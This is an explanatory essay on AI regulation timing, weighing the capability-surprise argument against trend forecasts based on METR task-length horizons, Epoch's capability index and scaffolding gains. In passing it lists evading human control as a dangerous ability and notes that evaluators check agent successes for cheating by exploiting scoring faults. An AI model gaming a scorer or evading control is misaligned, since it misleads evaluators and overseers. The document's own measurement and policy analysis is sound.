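# Are AI capability gains after pretraining predictable? Task-length trends and the argument from capability surprise

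## Capability surprise as an argument for regulation, and the reply from trends

Governments that want to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to act before or after a model shows a dangerous ability. One argument for acting early is based on capability surprise, which is when a model turns out to have an important ability that its developers or regulators did not expect at that time. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, rules written only after proof of danger may come too late. Skeptics of early regulation reply with the argument from trends, which holds that AI systems improve along measurable trends, so people can forecast the gains and write the rules in time. The dispute was first about what happens as models grow larger, and it is now mostly about gains that developers make after the first stage of training.

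### Where a model's abilities come from

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text across a vast body of writing and computer code. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

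People can also get more out of a model after it has been trained. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better scaffolding or some extra fine-tuning. A poor test result may therefore reflect a weak model or weak elicitation, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

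### The argument from capability surprise

The standard statement of the argument is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities include enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition covers models that "could" have these abilities because the authors wanted rules to bind before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

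Their reason was what they called the unexpected capabilities problem. Overall performance, which researchers measure by how well a model does on its training objective, had improved smoothly as developers added computing power, data and size. Particular abilities had sometimes improved quite suddenly. More could appear after release, when customers fine-tuned a model on their own data, connected it to a calculator or a search engine, or discovered that simply asking it to reason step by step improved its answers. The full argument runs as follows:

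1. Nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a new model will have, or when a given ability will appear, even though overall performance improves smoothly.
2. Testing cannot fully make up for this, because the range of possible tasks is too large to cover and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.
3. An ability that has reached the public is hard to take back. Users get around safeguards, and others can copy, reproduce or steal the model.
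4. Some of these abilities could cause harm so severe that remedies after the event would not be enough.
5. Regulators should therefore place duties on the developers of the most advanced models before anyone has shown a particular model to be dangerous.

A critic can accept these claims about severity and recall but still reject the conclusion by denying that dangerous abilities are unpredictable. Anderljung and colleagues allowed for this objection. They asked developers to predict a model's abilities from experiments on small versions before training the large one, and they called for more research into such prediction. But they said that no rigorous method existed in 2023. Without one, they suggested a crude test under which regulation would cover any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of computation, for example 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of those models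 would assess risks before release, allow outside scrutiny, and repeat the assessment when significant new information about a model's abilities emerged. Licensing was one possible way to enforce these requirements.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The first premise originally relied on research into emergent abilities, meaning those that small models lack and larger ones have. As models grew, researchers had seen scores jump on tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

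Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. If a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, its score when only a perfect answer counts is roughly p^5. As p climbs evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap. The average number of wrong digits, however, falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT-3 family and found the smooth improvement it implied. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two metrics, both of which give a question full credit or none.

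That result weakened the evidence for surprise without settling the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two exam-style benchmarks, models improved only once their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. Anderljung and colleagues raised a different objection that bears more directly on regulation. All-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a car either crashes or does not. A smooth substitute may exist for each of them, but it is much easier to find after the jump than before, when forecasters often do not know which substitute will track the outcome they care about. And if a harmful project needs a long chain of steps to go right, as many would, the danger follows the steep curve p^5 rather than the gentler curve of p.

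This dispute was about scale in pretraining. Once developers began to draw large gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, the surprise argument was extended to those gains, and the old tests for which models a law should cover began to look unreliable. In *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht observed that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act kept aiming at the technical paradigm of the day, only to find that it had moved on. He made the same complaint about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. By his account, its computation thresholds would have made it hard to classify the following year's frontier models.

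### The argument from trends

No critic of early regulation appears to have set out the opposing argument in full. Assembled from parts that different people have supplied, it has four steps:

1. Measures of AI progress capture the gains made after pretraining, because evaluators test the finished system.
2. On those measures, the gains have been regular.
3. Forecasters can extrapolate regular gains far enough ahead for lawmakers to act.
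4. Rules can therefore wait for evidence of danger, or take effect at a time that the curve suggests.

Two sets of data support the claim that capability gains are regular. The first comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of task an AI agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organization Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Combining benchmarks lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even though any one benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly.

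The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so that a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Statistical software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. What a point is worth depends on the benchmark. A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI.

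Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out. For models without reasoning training, the rate was 6 points a year. Progress was regular within each period but at very different rates, which partly supports both the argument from capability surprise and the reply from trends.

The straightness of the line also depends on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI can combine so many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to any outside quantity, such as hours of human work, but this makes the resulting number harder to interpret. A critical essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115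 to 130. The line is a sound basis for predicting scores on benchmarks like those that went into it, but a weaker one for saying that ability in some wider sense grows by equal amounts each year.

Some people who accept the third step, extrapolation, do not share the skeptics' conclusion. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a 2026 explainer for policymakers, Fox advises them to "watch the slope of the curve" more than the current reading. He concludes from the trend that governments are unprepared and should hurry. A forecastable trend can be a reason to legislate early or to wait, depending on how soon it reaches dangerous capabilities.

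Dean Ball made the plainest case that rules can wait in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay against SB 1047. If future models prove dangerous, he argued, "there will be time to update public policy." He thought that people who disagree must believe three things: that models will leap from harmless to catastrophic, that nobody will control the models that do, and that governments will sit idle while it happens over perhaps 6 to 18 months. He doubted that all three would happen. But he found the leap the most believable, since the damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target and need not be proportional to the attacker's skill. He was confident because companies can monitor how people use their models and frightened governments move fast, so this best-known case for waiting does not depend much on smooth progress.

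Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comes closer to the argument from trends. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he debated Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. Cotra asked why he expected progress to be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. He thought progress would be "continuous by default" and that researchers could help make it continuous by structuring their work properly. He also thought that without this assumption, policy arguments start to resemble a demand for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow.

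Only the first of these claims is about how AI develops. The third is about what counts as a fair policy argument, and it could be correct even if progress came in jumps. The second makes the warning depend on somebody doing the necessary work. Narayanan accepted this, saying that if no early sign appeared, the most likely reason would be too little of the right kind of measurement. So he supported Cotra's suggestion of much greater transparency about how AI companies use their own systems, which he considered a far lighter burden than restricting the release of open models. This version of the argument from trends therefore needs some regulation to ensure that measurement continues.

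Narayanan's opposition to licensing also does not depend on progress being continuous, so a failed forecast would not refute it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting access to dangerous abilities gains a few months at most, because openly available models are so close behind the leading ones. They would instead work on resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and looking for security flaws in hospitals and power grids. Such measures help with AI risks "regardless of when or where they occur."

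Defenders of the surprise argument have two replies. First, a trend fitted to the results of existing methods cannot be used to predict when a new method will arrive or how much it will improve capabilities. Second, a forecast of rising ability cannot be used to predict when models will become dangerous unless we know the hazard threshold, the level of ability at which a model would materially raise the risk of serious harm.

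Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, proposed a mechanism for the first reply. During a lull, computing power keeps getting cheaper and more people adopt AI products, so a new technical approach that arrives afterwards can use both at once. Regulators will meanwhile have relaxed. He concluded that governments should rely less on predictions of progress and build the expertise and access to follow whatever happens. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a change of method that came without the long plateau he had feared.

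### Three things a forecast might give

Much of the disagreement comes from using "predictable" for forecasts of quite different things. Extrapolation works best for one of these, the general level of ability. Extending Epoch AI's trend line to 1 January 2027 gives a score of about 170 for a new leading model, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. The interval covers uncertainty in the scores and the usual scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the trend continues.

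Forecasting a particular ability takes more than forecasting a general score. If the index already includes a benchmark for the ability, the ECI formula can convert the general score into a forecast for that benchmark. For example, a model at 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML. There is no such conversion for talking a novice through making a pathogen, or for breaking into a well-defended network, unless someone has built a good test and worked out how its results relate to the general score. Schaeffer and colleagues quote earlier researchers who made the same distinction, writing that performance is "predictable at a general level" while performance on a specific task can emerge abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues' own work makes specific tasks more predictable when they have a known smooth measure, but it does little for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

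The date at which danger begins is the hardest to forecast, because it also requires knowing the particular ability and the hazard threshold. That threshold depends on factors outside the model, such as how good the defenses are, which materials are easy to buy, and how skilled the attackers already were. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and added that the answer depends on whether future models help attackers more than defenders.

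Cotra asked Narayanan what should happen if a controlled trial showed that AI could already guide high school students through making smallpox. He hoped that testing would show such an ability approaching, so that governments could respond gradually. She asked what should happen if the first trial gave that result. Narayanan said he could then see some version of a pause in AI development being warranted, if the evidence was compelling and attackers could not just use open models of similar strength.

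## METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete

The main evidence for the argument from trends comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's measure ranks tasks by how long they take people, whereas the ECI uses arbitrary units. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take to complete it, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best time horizon to double.

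### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score automatically. The original paper by Kwa and colleagues used a set of 170 such tasks, called TH1, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about 8 hours.

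METR measures these lengths by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, giving them the same instructions as the AI agents and asking them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no human time.

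Each agent (a model plus its scaffolding) then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. METR now runs each agent six times per task, according to its web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

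METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes people t minutes, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so only the ratio of the task's length to the horizon matters. Software searches for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. At t = h the chance is 50%, and it reaches 80% at a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, for example, should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

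Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On their fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

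The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

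The human times also come from professionals METR hires who have never seen the project before, whereas most employees know their employer's code well. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors make repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half.

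### Why reliable work has a much shorter horizon

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use for work that is hard to check. Kwa and colleagues therefore also calculated 80% horizons. These were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for both findings. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes it, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. If its chance of getting through one such minute is q, its chance of getting through t minutes is q^t. The 50% horizon T is the length at which q^T equals one half, which makes the chance of success on a task of length t

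p = 2^(−t / T).

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and T is the agent's half-life. Solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p as T × ln(p) / ln(0.5). For 80% this is 0.32 T, about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 5-hour horizon at 50% would have horizons of about 97 minutes at 80%, 46 minutes at 90% and just over 4 minutes at 99%.

This is the same arithmetic as in Schaeffer and colleagues' five-digit answers, with minutes in place of digits. It explains why an agent that can complete one day's work may not complete two, since a 50% chance of success on each day gives a 25% chance of success on both. It also explains why the doubling times match, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability.

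Ord drew such curves over the results of six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal comparison. He also noticed that people do not follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would have reduced their success rate to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or the difference could come from pooling people of unequal skill, because the strongest keep the average up on long tasks.

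Ord's predicted ratio of a third did not hold for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 analysis for METR, traced much of this gap to the logistic curve used to fit the results. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve much shallower. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's record was now strictly better. The change brought the ratio much closer to a third, so Ord's model may describe these agents better than the published horizons suggest.

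### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR has changed its tasks twice since the original paper. TH1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. TH2, released in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

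| Models in the fit | Task set | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days (7 months) | Kwa and colleagues |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (5.4 months) | METR |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | METR |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days (3.6 months) | METR |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | METR |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | TH2 | about 3.6 months | Faisal |

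The choice of years changes the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On the TH1 tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 cuts the doubling time by about a third. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 for the years since 2023 cuts it by a fifth, because the new tasks lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Part of the apparent acceleration on TH1.1 therefore comes from the change in tasks, but not all of it, because TH1 also shows faster growth in recent years.

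Other calculations also show growth speeding up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025. After TH1.1 came out, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth in a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as in METR's November update. The fast rate has thus lasted through much of 2026 and is about twice the rate that Kwa and colleagues first reported.

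That difference has large practical effects, because a horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A 5-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 16 hours if it doubles every 7 months, 35 hours if every 4.3 months, and 50 hours if every 3.6 months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take just over five doublings, or about 35, 22 or 18 months at those rates. A legislature that planned around the original estimate would expect almost three years to prepare but might have only about 18 months.

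### Errors in the levels and errors in the slope

METR's measurements are least certain for the newest models, which are the starting point for extrapolating the trend. Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so they provide little evidence of where a strong agent starts to fail.

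The confidence intervals have grown accordingly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the two ends of the Mythos Preview interval are almost a year of progress apart, so the model could have been close to the trend or far above it.

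Horizon estimates for strong models are also sensitive to how METR analyzes its data. Until 3 March 2026, its software included a penalty on steep curves, which made every agent's curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry tried other reasonable choices, most of which lowered recent horizons further. Different curve shapes lowered them by as much as 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

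Barry was least sure about the effect of errors in the human times. He estimated that one in five of the researchers' estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because many of the longest recorded times will be too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, although Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

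A different correction accounts for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores. If someone gives up after ten hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, wrote in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026) that METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

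Kwa considered the slope of the trend more important and more trustworthy than individual horizons. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at the time, but he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports him. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. When predicting the date at which agents will reach a certain horizon, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 4.3 months, which is tolerable for planning legislation.

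An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data.

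On TH1.1, horizons rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two years later. That is about 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, a rough calculation gives 5.5 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. To bring the pace back to one doubling every seven months, METR's time estimates for the long tasks would have to be almost eight times too high. Barry's results make that unlikely, since treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. The exact rate of recent progress is uncertain, but mistimed tasks probably don't explain the acceleration.

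### What a doubling means

Some critics suspect that the method itself creates the smooth trend. The December 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the line. The post adds that METR mostly tests models it expects to advance the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve on this type of task.

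This is partly right. If a task set has as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, a steady gain of a few more tasks each year will appear as an exponentially growing horizon. But the formula does not make the gain steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, points out that METR does not use release dates when it fits the horizons, so the growth over time is an empirical finding, which they do not challenge. The point about developers is stronger. If companies train hardest on short programming problems with checkable answers, METR's tasks will show faster progress than most other work.

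Nguyen and Fithian worried that multiplying the horizon by ten may not always represent the same improvement. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. To check this, they used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to estimate how difficult each task was for the systems, then fitted difficulty against human time without assuming a straight line. The relation was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder.

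A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a much smaller improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new curve nearly matches METR's for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the most recent part of the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart. METR's figures for the GPT-4 period may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of task those models could complete. This fits the view that ability improves smoothly, but it also makes it harder to forecast which tasks agents can do. Where difficulty barely rises with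 task length, a small, regular gain in ability produces a jump in the length of task agents can complete. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may have other flat stretches, or steep ones, among tasks longer than those in TH1.1. If it were flat between a day and a month, agents would cross that range unusually fast, even if their ability kept growing at its usual rate.

The data also leave open which curve to extend. METR found that exponential growth fit the results for AI models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It has not adopted an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. In February 2026, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to the TH1.1 results in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and got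 very different forecasts, although the models' estimates for the past were similar.

Kwa accepts that the exponential trend may not last. He sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI system that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how much faster. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures group, changing the assumption about this can move the predicted arrival of the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The regularity of the trend so far does not rule out either date.

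Equal steps on METR's vertical axis, like equal steps on the ECI, need not be equal increases in ability. Human working time has equal units, but they measure task length rather than ability, and there is no reason to think that going from one hour to two hours requires as much additional ability as going from one week to two weeks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that no existing measure can show whether AI is improving exponentially or how large an improvement one model was.

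This objection defeats some uses of METR's chart but not others. We can check a forecast that agents will complete half of all month-long software tasks by a certain date without deciding how much more able those agents are. But a regulator cannot infer from the chart that the next doubling will add as much danger, or as much economic value, as the last one did. Kwa himself made a similar point when he wrote that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and need more human work to fix.

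### Other kinds of work

Almost all of METR's tasks are technical, self-contained and automatically scored, so the trend may not apply to other work. In follow-up research, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At a doubling time of seven months, computer use would be three to four years behind software. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

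METR generally replies that the levels differ between domains but the trends are similarly exponential. It also has some evidence for this within software. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features common in real work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on equally long clean ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. Progress was faster on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software projects, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the difference came partly from how people had estimated the repair times.

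In some domains, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, so a time horizon means little. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with questions about videos, where the time a task took people had little relation to whether the AI succeeded. OpenAI had a similar result on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

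METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program checks whether it passes certain tests. Companies have begun to measure their own agents on everyday work, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates horizons for such work that are far shorter than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies.

METR's November 2026 update addresses this problem by including tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Models still made some progress at designing tests. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the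 bar."

Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and METR's trend has mostly measured such work. The only evidence on judgment so far is a rating that has crossed a threshold. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

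## Gains from scaffolding and prompting on an unchanged model

Each point on METR's chart shows what one model achieved in one scaffold. A better scaffold or prompt, written later, may improve the same model's performance without changing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as one reason to expect surprises. The argument from trends is an adequate reply only if people can predict these gains too.

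### Expressing a gain as extra training

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since five points on one test may take far more ability than five points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's pretraining computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

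1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and record its score p.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a new prompt or tool, and record the new score q.
3. Estimate how much computation C′ a model without the enhancement would need to score q.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and trained a second copy to pick the best one. Together, the two copies outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that worked without such help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the second copy took only about 0.05% as much computation as pretraining, but producing each answer then took about 200 times as much computation as before.

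Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The estimates ranged from about 5 to more than 3,900. The highest was for InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model to follow instructions, on a test of following instructions. The same method gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

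InstructGPT changes the model's weights, as do several of the other techniques. These four leave them alone:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of an answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting: put a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought: ask the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
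| LATS: an agent that explores several approaches and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | About 80 times |
| Extra sampling: generate 1,000 times as many candidate programs | More than 100 on programming contests | About 1,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their figures from the papers that introduced each technique, and people rarely write papers about techniques that failed. Most of the figures are also lower bounds, because the data showed only that an enhanced model had beaten a particular larger one. When they tried to calculate exact values by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, the results were erratic. For example, Minerva, a Google model, was fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers and chose its final answer by majority vote. Its estimated gain was 6 on one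 mathematics benchmark and 1.2 million on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

The compute-equivalent gain shows that cheap changes can greatly improve a model, but it describes existing techniques. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding more, but did not know how the gains would change as models grew or how much several techniques would add in combination. Eli and Joel addressed future gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* and warned readers that their work contained a lot of guesswork.

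### METR's attempt to improve GPT-4

METR (2024) tested how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements. It gave 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server or building a simple website, to agents based on successive versions of GPT-4. In the same basic scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on 30%. OpenAI's post-training produced that gain, which was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

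METR then left the June model unchanged and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent's ability dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned the model for such work.

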